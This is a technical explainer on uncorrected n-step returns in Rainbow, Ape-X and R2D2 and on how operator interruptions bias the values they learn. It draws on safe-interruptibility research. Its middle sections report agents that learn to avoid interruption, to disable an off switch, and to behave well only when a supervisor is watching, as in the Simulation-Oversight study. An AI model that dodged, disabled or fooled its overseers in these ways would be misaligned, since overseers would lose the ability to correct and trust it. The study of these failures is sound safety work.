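# Uncorrected n-step returns in Rainbow, Ape-X and R2D2, and how interruptions enter the learned values

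## Background: learning values from actions someone else chose

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Many agents do this by estimating each action's value, which is how much reward it leads to. That value depends on how the agent behaves afterwards, because later actions also affect the reward. On-policy methods estimate values for the behaviour that produced the data, while off-policy methods estimate them for a different behaviour, usually the best one the agent has found so far. In principle, off-policy methods can learn from any source of data, such as an older version of the agent, a random explorer or a person at the controls.

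Rainbow, Ape-X and R2D2 are three agents that DeepMind researchers built between 2017 and 2019 to play Atari video games. They usually count as off-policy, but they train on several consecutive recorded rewards without adjusting for who chose the actions that earned them. Researchers call the result an uncorrected n-step return. The value these agents learn for an action therefore depends partly on what the data-gathering policy did next, including anything a human supervisor or a safety system made it do.

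### Q-values, the greedy policy and replay

At each time step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$ (such as the picture on a game screen), takes an action $a_t$, receives a numerical reward $r_t$ and arrives in a new state $s_{t+1}$. Its aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with distant rewards counting for less. A reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its original value.

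A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the discounted sum of rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following a given policy. The action $a$ can be any action, even one the policy would never take, because the policy governs only the actions after it. The greedy policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

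An agent that always acted greedily would never find out whether some untried action is better, so in training it also explores. The simplest method, ε-greedy exploration, picks a random action with a small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. Training therefore involves two policies. The behaviour policy, $\mu$, is the rule that produced the actions in the data, including the effects of exploration, outdated copies of the agent's network and any override from outside. The target policy, $\pi$, is the one whose value the agent is meant to learn, which for the agents discussed here is the greedy policy.

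Replay memory widens the gap between the policy that chose the actions and the policy being valued. All three agents descend from DQN, the deep Q-network that DeepMind published in 2015, which keeps a large store of its experience and trains on random batches from it. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this lets each piece of experience serve in many updates, and it steadies training because a random batch mixes moments that lie far apart. But most of the data then comes from earlier versions of the agent. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton (2019) point out in *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the policy at the time of storing may differ from the policy at the time of sampling. So even an agent that only tries to value its own current behaviour, including its exploration, trains on data from a slightly different policy.

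### One-step targets

The agent improves a Q-value by moving it a little way towards a target, a fresh estimate that it computes from a piece of logged experience. In one-step Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, the target for $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1}, a).$$

The one-step target is one real reward plus the agent's own discounted estimate of all later rewards. Using an estimate in place of rewards not yet seen is called bootstrapping.

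Now average this target over everything random in the environment, for a given state $s$ and action $a$. Write $r(s,a)$ for the expected reward and $P(s'|s,a)$ for the probability of arriving in $s'$:

$$r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The behaviour policy $\mu$ does not appear in this expression. The update changes the Q-value of the logged action in the logged state, so who chose that action, and why, does not matter as long as the state captures everything that affects what happens next. The update does not use the next action in the log, because it takes a maximum over the agent's estimates instead.

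The policy $\mu$ does control which combinations of state and action come up, and how often. If the agent stores a separate value for each combination, Q-learning provably converges to the optimal values as long as every combination keeps coming up and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

Suppose a warehouse robot leaves its dock and reaches a shelf, with no reward for the trip. At the shelf it can pick up a parcel, which earns a reward of 10, or wait, which earns nothing. Either action ends the episode. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the robot already has the right Q-values at the shelf, 10 for picking up and 0 for waiting, the one-step target for leaving the dock is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The target is 9 even in runs where the robot waited at the shelf because it was exploring.

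Sarsa, an on-policy relative of Q-learning, differs in a single term. Its target is

$$r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}),$$

where $a_{t+1}$ is the next action that the agent actually took. (The name spells out the ingredients: state, action, reward, state, action.) If the robot waits in 30% of runs, the Sarsa target for leaving the dock is 9 in the other 70% and 0 in those, an average of 6.3. That is no mistake on Sarsa's part. For a robot that will go on waiting 30% of the time, leaving the dock really is worth 6.3.

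### n-step targets and their interior actions

Nothing forces the agent to bootstrap after one reward. An n-step target adds up $n$ logged rewards first:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \;+\; \gamma^n \max_a Q(s_{t+n}, a).$$

Longer targets carry rewards back to earlier states up to $n$ times as fast (Li, Zhou and Levine, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*). For example, a reward 30 steps ahead takes six rounds of five-step updates to reach the current state, compared with 30 rounds of one-step updates. Longer targets also depend less on the agent's own estimates, which are poor early in training. Errors in these estimates compound from step to step because each estimate is used to compute the next (Li, Park and Levine, 2025, *Decoupled Q-Chunking*).

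The logged steps that one target covers form its window. For $n = 3$ the window looks like this, with boxes around the actions that cause the trouble:

$$s_t,\; a_t,\; r_t,\; s_{t+1},\; \boxed{a_{t+1}},\; r_{t+1},\; s_{t+2},\; \boxed{a_{t+2}},\; r_{t+2},\; s_{t+3}$$

The boxed ones are the interior actions, the $n-1$ actions in a window after the first. The action $a_t$ is still an input to the Q-value, and at $s_{t+3}$ the target still takes a maximum over estimates. The interior actions get neither treatment. They decide which rewards go into the sum and which state the agent bootstraps from, yet the Q-value under revision is a function of $s_t$ and $a_t$ alone. The averaged target for $n=2$ shows the effect:

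$$r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a) \sum_{a'} \mu(a'|s') \Big[ r(s',a') + \gamma \sum_{s''} P(s''|s',a') \max_{a''} Q(s'',a'') \Big].$$

This formula replaces the one-step formula's maximum over $a'$ with an average weighted by $\mu$. In the warehouse example, the two-step target for leaving the dock is 9 in the runs where the robot picked up the parcel and 0 in the runs where it waited. The average under $\mu$ is 6.3, the same value Sarsa gives, but this update rule was supposed to give 9.

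A one-step target has no interior actions, Rainbow's three-step target has two, and R2D2's five-step target has four. Each interior action is another chance to depart from the greedy policy. An agent that has three possible actions and explores at random one step in ten picks a non-greedy action on about 6.7% of steps. Even without stale data or outside overrides, about 13% of its three-step windows and 24% of its five-step windows contain at least one interior action that the greedy policy would not have taken. *SACn* (2025), a paper on multi-step returns for a different off-policy algorithm, says that DQN avoids this mismatch by using single-step targets and that Rainbow mitigates it by using a small $n$.

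We can test whether the missing input causes the bias by adding it back. Li and colleagues train a Q-function that takes a whole sequence of actions as input, so the logged rewards come from exactly the actions being evaluated, and the bias from off-policy data disappears. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* explains that this works only if the actions in the sequence did not depend on the states reached along the way. A person who intervenes after seeing what state the agent has reached violates that condition.

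Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton hesitate to class n-step Q-learning as off-policy, and remark that when $n$ is above 1 it is unclear which policy's values an ordinary Q-function learns. *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* (Rowland, Dabney and Munos, 2020) shows that if the behaviour and target policies stay fixed, the values converge to those of a hybrid that alternates between the two, but in a learning agent both policies change.

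### The importance ratio, and what "uncorrected" leaves out

Statisticians have a standard remedy for data that comes from the wrong distribution, which is to reweight it. The importance ratio of a logged action is its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi(a_i|s_i)}{\mu(a_i|s_i)}.$$

Actions that $\pi$ favours more than $\mu$ does get a weight above 1, and actions that $\pi$ would never take get a weight of 0. The importance-weighted n-step target multiplies each reward by the ratios of the interior actions that led up to it:

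$$r_t + \rho_{t+1}\gamma r_{t+1} + \rho_{t+1}\rho_{t+2}\gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \rho_{t+1}\cdots\rho_{t+n-1}\,\gamma^n \max_a Q(s_{t+n},a).$$

In the averaged two-step target above, the ratio cancels $\mu(a'|s')$ and leaves $\pi(a'|s')$ in its place. The product starts at $a_{t+1}$ because the first action is an input and needs no correction. It stops at $a_{t+n-1}$ because the value at the last state already takes every action into account. *Soft Q(λ)* (2026) uses the same range of ratios for a variant of Q-learning whose target policy keeps some randomness, and gives the same reason for stopping at $a_{t+n-1}$.

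An uncorrected target is this formula with every $\rho$ set to 1. Rowland and colleagues use "uncorrected" in this sense, to distinguish these targets from importance-weighted ones.

In the warehouse, picking up has a ratio of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and waiting has a ratio of 0. The two-step targets become 12.86 in 70% of runs and 0 in the rest, so they average to the correct value of 9, though no single target equals 9. Longer windows spread the targets further. If the behaviour policy agrees with the greedy policy 70% of the time at each of four interior actions, the bootstrapped term gets a weight of about 4.2 in 24% of windows and vanishes in the other 76%. The estimates are right on average but individually very noisy. Rowland and colleagues report that importance-weighted targets are often too unstable to use, which people usually attribute to this noise. Uncorrected targets are less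 noisy, but their average is wrong.

Reweighting also requires $\mu$ to give some probability to every action that $\pi$ would take, however much data there is. If something stops the robot every time it reaches the shelf, the log contains no examples with a parcel, so there are none to reweight.

To compute the ratios, the agent has to store each interior action and the probability that the behaviour policy gave it, and Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton extended their replay memory to do so. The multi-step recipe in *Reinforcement Learning* stores only the first state and action, the summed reward, the last state, and a flag for whether the episode ended. The interior actions can't be recovered from this record, so the agent can't correct for them. The survey says that the target is strictly valid only when the intermediate actions come from the current greedy policy, and it proposes training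 on recent experience so that this holds approximately. Using recent experience reduces the mismatch caused by outdated copies of the network, but not the mismatch caused by exploration or a recent override.

An interruption is an override of this kind, in which something outside the agent replaces its chosen action with another. The warehouse arithmetic did not depend on why the robot waited. A supervisor who presses a stop button in 30% of runs leaves the same log as a robot that explores in 30% of runs, so in both cases the two-step target averages 6.3 and the one-step target stays at 9. Under certain conditions, interruptions during training provably do not change which policy a one-step Q-learning agent finally learns. Rainbow, Ape-X and R2D2 use n-step targets instead, which leaves open whether they learn from a person's override of an action inside the n-step window.

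## One-step Q-learning under interruption: the guarantee and its conditions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) proves that interruptions need not change what a one-step Q-learner finally learns. Its first example is a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. The designers want the robot to go outside, but if the shutdowns count as part of the task, going outside earns less reward than they intended, and the robot has a reason to stay in and sort.

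### Interruptions as a change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to change the agent's behaviour and leave the environment unchanged. During an interruption the agent follows a different policy, so the logged actions look like the agent's own choices.

The scheme has three ingredients. A function $I(s)$, between 0 and 1, indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, for instance because an operator has pressed a button or the robot has reached the edge of a cliff. An imposed policy, $\pi^{INT}$, picks the actions during the interruption. A number $\theta_t$, also between 0 and 1, limits how often a called-for interruption takes effect at time $t$. If $\pi$ now stands for the policy the agent would follow when left alone, exploration included, the behaviour policy is

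$$\mu_t(a|s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{INT}(a|s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a|s).$$

The probability that an override takes effect, $\theta_t$, starts below 1 because if an override took effect every time in some state, the agent would never try its other actions there and could not learn their values. The definition of safe interruptibility requires $\theta_t$ to rise to 1 in the long run.

That definition considers an agent that learns under interruptions up to time $t$ and is never interrupted afterward. It compares the value of the agent's own policy $\pi$ from then on with the value of the best policy for the uninterrupted task. The agent is safely interruptible if, for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{INT}$, some sequence $\theta_t$ rising to 1 makes the gap between these values shrink to zero. A weaker version requires this only of the average gap over time. The agent may earn very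 little while people keep interrupting it, as long as it eventually acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

### Why Q-learning qualifies and Sarsa does not

Q-learning satisfies the strong version. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state can be reached from every other, and that rewards are bounded. It also assumes a table of values and shrinking step sizes, which Q-learning needs to converge in any case.

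The averaged one-step target does not contain $\mu$, and an interruption in this scheme changes only $\mu$, so it leaves the averaged update unchanged. That update is also a contraction, meaning that applying it to two different tables of Q-values multiplies the largest difference between them by at most $\gamma$. It therefore has a single fixed point, the optimal Q-values, and the noisy updates converge to it as long as every state-action pair keeps occurring. If exploration then fades out, the agent's own policy becomes greedy with respect to the optimal values and is therefore optimal.

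The hard part is to keep every combination coming up while someone overrides the agent. With $m$ actions and exploration rate $\varepsilon$, the chance that the agent executes any particular action is at least $\varepsilon(1-\theta)/m$. Orseau and Armstrong let both factors shrink with the number of visits $n$ to the state, setting $\varepsilon = c/\sqrt{n}$ and $\theta = 1 - c'/\sqrt{n}$ for constants $c$ and $c'$ between 0 and 1. The bound becomes

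$$\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\theta)}{m} = \frac{c\,c'}{m\,n}.$$

The sum of $1/n$ over all visits is infinite, so the agent tries every action infinitely often, but the tries may be rare. With four actions and both constants at 1, the lower bound on the average number of tries of a given action in the first million visits is less than four. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such slow schedules are meant for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that faster ones may work in practice.

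People who train physical robots run into the same problem. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that in uncertain situations, letting a robot explore within safety limits often worked better than frequent human guidance. Its procedure has the operator take over completely for the first three to five episodes, then let the robot explore after a severe deviation, and give another full demonstration only after five failed episodes in a row.

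Sarsa fails because its target contains the next action that the agent actually took. Under interruption its fixed point satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\Big[\theta I(s') \sum_{a'} \pi^{INT}(a'|s')\,Q(s',a') + \big(1-\theta I(s')\big)\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big],$$

which mixes the imposed policy into the values. Orseau and Armstrong show with two states that this can change the policy. In the first state, action $b$ pays 0.9 and the agent stays where it is, while action $a$ pays 1 and leads to the second state. There $a$ pays 1 again, but an interruption forces $b$, which pays nothing. With $\gamma = 0.5$, always choosing $a$ is worth 2 if nobody interrupts. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, it is worth no more than 1.75, and staying in the first state with $b$ is worth 1.8. Sarsa learns to stay away from the place where people interrupt it.

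Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change to Sarsa, which they call Safe Sarsa. It samples a fresh next action from the agent's own policy and uses that action in the target, regardless of what the agent actually did next. On average, this update equals that of an uninterrupted Sarsa agent, so it has the same fixed point.

El Mhamdi and colleagues generalize the contrast by calling a learning rule neutral if it meets two conditions. The update must not use $\theta$, and given the state, the action and the current Q-values, the rest of the logged experience must not depend on $\theta$ either. Q-learning's logged experience meets the second condition because the reward and the next state depend only on the state and the executed action. The logged experience for Sarsa, or for an n-step target with $n$ above 1, does not meet it because it includes at least one later action.

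The proof covers Q-learning with tables but not with neural networks. In a network, an update for one state also shifts the values of others, so how often overrides steer the agent into each part of the environment can affect the learned values.

### Overrides that depend on the whole policy

A human overseer may inspect the agent's plans or run its policy in a simulator before she lets it act, as well as following a rule about which states are dangerous. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, model such cases with a modified-action Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of a reinforcement-learning task, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. The modified version adds a function $P_A(a|\pi,s)$, the probability that action $a$ reaches the environment in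 state $s$ when the agent submits the policy $\pi$. They call $\pi$ the virtual policy and the distribution of executed actions the empirical policy, which is another name for the behaviour policy.

In an ordinary task, several ways of stating the agent's objective come to the same thing. With overrides they come apart.

Reward maximisation means finding the virtual policy that earns the most reward with the overrides in force. Evolution strategies pursue this objective by trying many policies and building on those that score well. They use only each policy's total reward, so if dodging or fooling the overseer increases that total, the best-scoring policy does so.

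Q-learning's objective is Bellman optimality, which holds when each Q-value equals the average of its one-step targets. $P_A$ does not appear in those targets, so the solution is the optimal Q-function of the task without overrides, no matter how the overrides depend on the policy. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to this solution, which extends the earlier theorem to a much wider class of overrides than stop buttons. The proof still requires every pair of state and executed action to occur infinitely often, which ε-greedy exploration no longer guarantees once actions can be overridden.

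The third objective, policy value, replaces the maximum in Q-learning with the value of one particular next action, but which action is ambiguous. If the agent draws it from the virtual policy, the result is Virtual Sarsa, the same update as Safe Sarsa, which converges to the same values as Q-learning. If the agent uses the action that was executed, the result is Empirical Sarsa, whose Q-values are the true values of an agent that people will continue to override. Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one, because it still picks its current action as if it were sure to be executed. It may also have no stable policy to converge to. In one example, the overseer replaces an action only if the policy chooses it with certainty. The action looks best at any lower probability but not at certainty, so no policy is stable.

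Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms in an environment called Simulation-Oversight. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the one it did not choose. Completing the task gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 1 and 3, and aborting gives -3. Whenever the agent lands in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation and forces the agent to abort if the policy exploits the flaw there. Each algorithm ended with the same policy in all 100 training runs. They also ran two small gridworlds, one where the agent can disable its own off switch and one where it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which random actions replace 90% of its choices. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules of Simulation-Oversight.

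| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Drinks whisky | Disables off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | No | Yes |

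The supervisor repeatedly vetoes Q-learning's attempts to exploit. With an exploration rate of 0.1 and three actions, Q-learning chooses a non-exploiting action in about 6.7% of the supervisor's simulations. The supervisor then lets Q-learning's own action through in reality, and this happens often enough for it to learn that exploiting there gives a reward of 3. The evolution strategy gets the most reward by behaving well in simulation and exploiting in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's failure is arguably preferable because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the overseer.

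The results also show that an algorithm's response to such modifications depends on whether executed actions enter its target, not on whether it learns on-policy or off-policy. Jan Leike and colleagues, who designed the original versions of the two gridworlds, had found that Q-learning ignores the modifications while Sarsa adapts to them, and guessed that this was because Q-learning is off-policy and Sarsa is on-policy. But Virtual Sarsa is also on-policy, and it behaves like Q-learning.

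Langlois and Everitt also draw causal diagrams to work out which algorithms have an incentive to get around overrides. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, including Everitt, later redrew the main diagram in *Discovering Agents* (2022) because the original could suggest that the agent sees the override before it acts. They also doubt that such diagrams reliably show incentives unless they meet an extra condition. The convergence proofs do not use the diagrams.

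### What the log has to record

These theorems assume that each record contains the state, the action that was actually executed, the reward and the next state. In the warehouse example, the supervisor forces the robot to wait at the shelf in 30% of runs. If the logged action in those runs is "wait", one-step Q-learning correctly values picking up the parcel at 10 and leaving the dock at 9.

Suppose instead that the log records the action the robot proposed. The logged action is then "pick up" in every run, and the reward is 0 in 30% of runs. The value of picking up falls to 7 and the value of leaving the dock to 6.3, as with the two-step target. If a second shelf at the same distance offers a parcel worth 8 and nobody interrupts there, leaving for that shelf is worth 7.2, and the robot will choose the wrong shelf. Langlois and Everitt describe the general effect, in which an agent that observes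 its actions before they are modified treats the override as part of how the environment works.

Many designers deliberately record the proposed action rather than the executed one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys systems in which a safety layer checks every action and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. Of the 13 systems whose training record it identifies, 11 log the proposed action, six of them with an added penalty, and two log the executed one. In the paper's own tests on a simulated drone, averaged over five learning algorithms, logging the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Logging the executed action made results worse when the layer substituted a random safe action, but improved them when it substituted the nearest safe one. Only one of the five algorithms, DQN, is a form of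 Q-learning, so these averages are weak evidence about Q-learning in particular. The safety layer also stays on after training, so an agent that learns to avoid triggering it is doing what its designers want.

Recent work on robots with human operators tends to keep more information. *OHP-RL* (2026) stores both the executed action and the rejected proposal whenever a person takes over. The basic value update uses the executed action, and the rejected proposal serves only as a negative example in a separate part of the training.

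A reward that depends on the interruption also breaks the guarantee, even if the log has the right action. *Q-OIL* (2026) describes a case where the agent receives a bonus, rather than a penalty, on steps where a person intervenes. The bonus encourages the agent to explore what the person did. According to *Q-OIL*, bootstrapping with a single value function would carry the bonus back to earlier steps and reinforce the actions that triggered the intervention. The method therefore learns a second value function from the task reward alone and bootstraps from that one.

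The imposed action must also be one that the robot could have taken itself. Suppose the supervisor lifts the robot as it reaches for the parcel and sets it down at the dock. The robot has no action for being carried. If the log records "pick up" instead, picking up appears to return the robot to the dock in 30% of attempts, and its value settles at about 9.25. The loss is small because the robot can try again, but Q-learning has still treated the interruption as part of the task. The same error occurs in Orseau and Armstrong's rain example. Making the robot drive back under its own power causes no such error, provided the log records the driving.

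The relevant action can also be missing because someone else took it. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often brakes by hand, except when Bob's car is so close behind that he fears a collision. Bob's car learns that following too closely keeps the traffic moving. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that agents can avoid learning from interruptions in this way if they observe everyone's actions, but that agents that see only their own actions can fail to avoid it, even in very simple games.

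Finally, the log must not record an interruption as the end of the episode. Suppose the supervisor switches the robot off as it arrives at the shelf, and the software ends the episode there. No rewards follow the end of an episode, so the target drops its bootstrapped term. The target for leaving the dock is then 0 in 30% of runs and 9 in the rest, which again averages 6.3. If the log records only that the robot reached the shelf, the target is 9 every time.

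Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues measured this effect in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), using time limits instead of a supervisor. Their gridworld has one goal with a reward of 50 and another with a reward of 20. Each move gives a reward of -1, and every episode stops after three steps. One-step Q-learning that treated the time limit as a real ending always headed for the nearest goal. When it kept bootstrapping at the time limit, it learned to head for the goal with the reward of 50. Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping at any early stop that the environment did not cause.

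They also found that the mistake does more harm with a replay memory. In a second gridworld, a larger memory made learning much worse when timeouts were logged as endings, and made almost no difference when they weren't. They attribute this to timeouts becoming more or less frequent as the agent's behaviour changes, which makes old records of them misleading. Interruptions can change in frequency for the same reason. We can't simply delete the interrupted episodes either, because that can leave a lasting bias of its own, as the forum post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* argues.

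### When an agent should not ignore overrides

An agent that ignores overrides also ignores damage to itself. The whisky gridworld is a small example. A Q-learning agent drinks the whisky because it computes its values as if it will act optimally afterwards, but it then moves at random. A robot that has burnt out a motor, or is about to, is in a similar position.

The loss of reward can be large. Langlois and Everitt built a task whose three actions give rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and in which a faulty mechanism tends to execute whichever actions the policy makes least likely. Q-learning learned to choose the best action every time and received an average reward of −0.46, while the evolution strategy learned to choose the worst action most of the time and received 0.55.

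Outsiders can also exploit the agent's indifference to interruption. In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) add an adversary to the agent and its operator. They show that the designer must then trade off the probability that the agent ends up with the optimal policy against the probability that it escapes a dangerous situation created by the adversary.

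None of the four algorithms in the table both avoided the whisky and left the off switch alone. Langlois and Everitt note that the designer can get both behaviours from Q-learning by choosing which action to log. If the log records the executed action for the off switch and the proposed action for the whisky, Q-learning ignores the off switch's overrides and learns to avoid the whisky's. This works only if the replacement action depends on nothing more than the state and what the policy does in that state. It would not work for the supervisor in Simulation-Oversight, whose veto in reality depends on what the policy does in simulation.

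## A corridor with an interruption, worked by hand

An example with two decisions is enough to show how an override can change what an n-step learner prefers. An agent starts each episode at a fork. "Long" takes it along a detour with a total reward of 8 and no interruptions. "Short" gives no reward and takes it to a corridor cell, c. At c, "forward" gives a reward of 10 and "retreat" gives 0, and either action ends the episode. Rewards are undiscounted ($\gamma = 1$). The agent tries to go forward whenever it reaches c, but with probability $p = 0.5$ an operator imposes "retreat".

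This setup avoids the logging errors that break the one-step guarantee. The log records the executed action, and "retreat" is an action the agent could have chosen itself, which ends the episode no matter who chooses it. To keep the arithmetic simple, the agent explores only at the fork.

### One-step and two-step values

Suppose the replay memory holds ten visits to c, and the operator interrupted five of them. For a one-step learner, those five are examples of "retreat" and teach it that retreating is worth 0. The other five are examples of "forward" and teach it that going forward is worth 10. The memory also holds ten examples of "short" at the fork, and all ten give the same target:

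$$0 + \max(10,\,0) = 10.$$

The one-step agent values "short" at 10 and "long" at 8, so it takes the short route.

A two-step target for "short" also includes the reward logged at c. It is 0 + 10 = 10 in the five episodes without an interruption and 0 + 0 = 0 in the other five, so it averages 5. "Long" is still worth 8, so the two-step agent takes the detour. If the operator then left permanently, the agent would keep collecting 8 per episode when it could collect 10.

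Careful logging does not help here, because the average for "short" is 5 whether the log records the right action at c, the wrong one, or none.

The two-step agent still learns the right values at c, because a window that starts there has no interior actions. Its table values the best action at c at 10 and the move to c, which earns no reward, at 5. Both values are right for an agent that is stopped half the time, but they cannot both be right for a greedy agent. One-step learning would shrink this mismatch to zero, but Wu and Chen (2023) point out in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that multi-step learning need not, even in a deterministic environment. In the corridor, the mismatch stays at 0 + 10 − 5 = 5 however long training continues.

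*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) describes the same pattern, in which a good decision gets a low value because poor decisions follow it in the records.

### When the choice flips

For a general $p$, the two-step value of "short" is $10(1-p)$. It falls below 8 when $p$ exceeds 0.2, so the agent takes the detour if the operator interrupts more than one visit in five.

An imposed retreat lowers the return by 10, and the short route is better than the detour by 2. The agent's choice flips when $p$ times the loss exceeds this margin, so when $p > 2/10$. If retreating were worth 6, it would lower the return by only 4, and the operator could interrupt up to half of the visits without changing the agent's choice. If instead the detour were worth 9.5, interrupting 5% of visits would be enough for a tie. In one of their proofs, Rowland and colleagues similarly reason that the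 greedy policy cannot change if every Q-value is off by less than half the smallest gap between a best action and the runner-up.

The agent averages over the records it trains on, so $p$ in this calculation is the share of interrupted visits among the visits to c in the replay memory (assuming that it samples them evenly), not the operator's current rate of interruption. Suppose the operator interrupts 500 of the first 1,000 visits and then stops. If the memory keeps everything, the share falls to 20% only after another 1,500 visits. By the time the operator stops, the agent prefers the detour and takes the short route only when it explores. If that happens in 5% of episodes, the 1,500 visits take about 30,000 episodes. The share falls sooner if the memory discards its oldest records. The one-step agent doesn't have this delay, because the interruptions don't affect its learned values.

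The corridor also shows that the guarantee for one-step Q-learning does not extend to two-step targets. If the operator calls for an override at every visit to c, the share of interrupted visits approaches 1 under every schedule that safe interruptibility allows, and the two-step value of "short" approaches 0. The agent therefore still chooses the detour when the interruptions end.

### The bias as a sum of advantages

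The same calculation works for any task and any window length. Let $Q^*$ stand for the true optimal values, and write $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$ for the value of acting optimally from state $s$. The advantage of an action is the difference between its value and that of the best action in the same state:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

A best action has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. At c, "forward" has an advantage of 0 and "retreat" has an advantage of −10.

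Now suppose that the agent already has the true values and bootstraps from them. Any error in the average target must then come from the logged part of the window. By the definition of $Q^*$, taking action $a_k$ in state $s_k$ is worth the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. On average, therefore,

$$r_k = Q^*(s_k,a_k) - \gamma V^*(s_{k+1}).$$

Substituting this for each reward in a three-step target gives

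$$\big[Q^*(s_0,a_0) - \gamma V^*(s_1)\big] + \gamma\big[Q^*(s_1,a_1) - \gamma V^*(s_2)\big] + \gamma^2\big[Q^*(s_2,a_2) - \gamma V^*(s_3)\big] + \gamma^3 V^*(s_3).$$

The two terms in $V^*(s_3)$ cancel. Each remaining $V^*$ pairs up with the $Q^*$ of the action that the log shows in that state, which leaves

$$Q^*(s_0,a_0) + \gamma A^*(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 A^*(s_2,a_2).$$

For any $n$, the average error of the target is

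$$\text{bias} = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \gamma^k\, \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[A^*(s_k,a_k)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\mu$ denotes the average over what happens when the behaviour policy chooses the interior actions. For $n=1$ the sum is empty and the bias is zero.

This is the derivation that Ghanem and Ghogho (2026), in *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, give, except that they reverse the sign and count one discounted "suboptimality gap" for each interior action. Chance events in the environment add noise to single targets, but the noise averages to zero. (This assumes that whoever picks an action knows no more about its outcome than the state reveals. An operator who steps in because she sees a hazard that the state leaves out violates the assumption, and she distorts one-step targets too.)

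In the corridor, the two-step window has only one interior action, the one at c. Its expected advantage is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−10) = −5, and adding this to 10 gives the value of 5 found above.

No term in the sum can be positive, so if the bootstrap uses true values, the bias can only lower a Q-value. Abraham and colleagues build their method on the same fact, that following a logged sequence of actions and then behaving optimally cannot do better on average than behaving optimally from the start. With a fixed behaviour policy, a longer window adds terms without removing any.

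As in the warehouse, the target does not depend on who chose an action or why. An imposed action does not change the target if it is as good as the best one available. Suppose that "retreat" sent the agent back to the fork instead of ending the episode. The agent could then try again, and without discounting, the two-step target in an interrupted episode would be 0 + 0 + 10, the same as in any other. An override can even improve a target when the operator replaces an exploring agent's poor action with the best one.

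But the formula measures an override by the reward the agent loses, which is not always what the designers care about. If a robot is about to do something harmful that its reward function doesn't penalize, stopping it protects people but lowers its reward, so the formula counts the stop as a loss. The overrides that correct a faulty reward function are therefore also the ones that change the learned values, and the more reward they prevent, the larger the change.

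The sign is less certain during training, when the agent bootstraps from imperfect values and the greedy policy may be poor. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same sum for deterministic policies, using the agent's own action values. They note that a logged action usually looks worse than the current policy's choice, because the policy is trained to pick actions with high values, but that it can look better. Wu and Chen call the bias beneficial when the logged actions give a higher target than the current policy would have. For example, if a new agent in the corridor has only ever retreated at c, the two-step target for "short" rises to 10 the first time an operator imposes "forward", while a one-step learner has to learn the value of "forward" first.

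### The policy that the learned values describe

The advantage formula covers one round of updates from true values. A learning agent bootstraps from values that earlier rounds have already biased, so we also need the fixed point, where another round changes nothing on average. At the fixed point,

$$Q(s_0,a_0) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{n-1} + \gamma^n \max_a Q(s_n,a)\Big].$$

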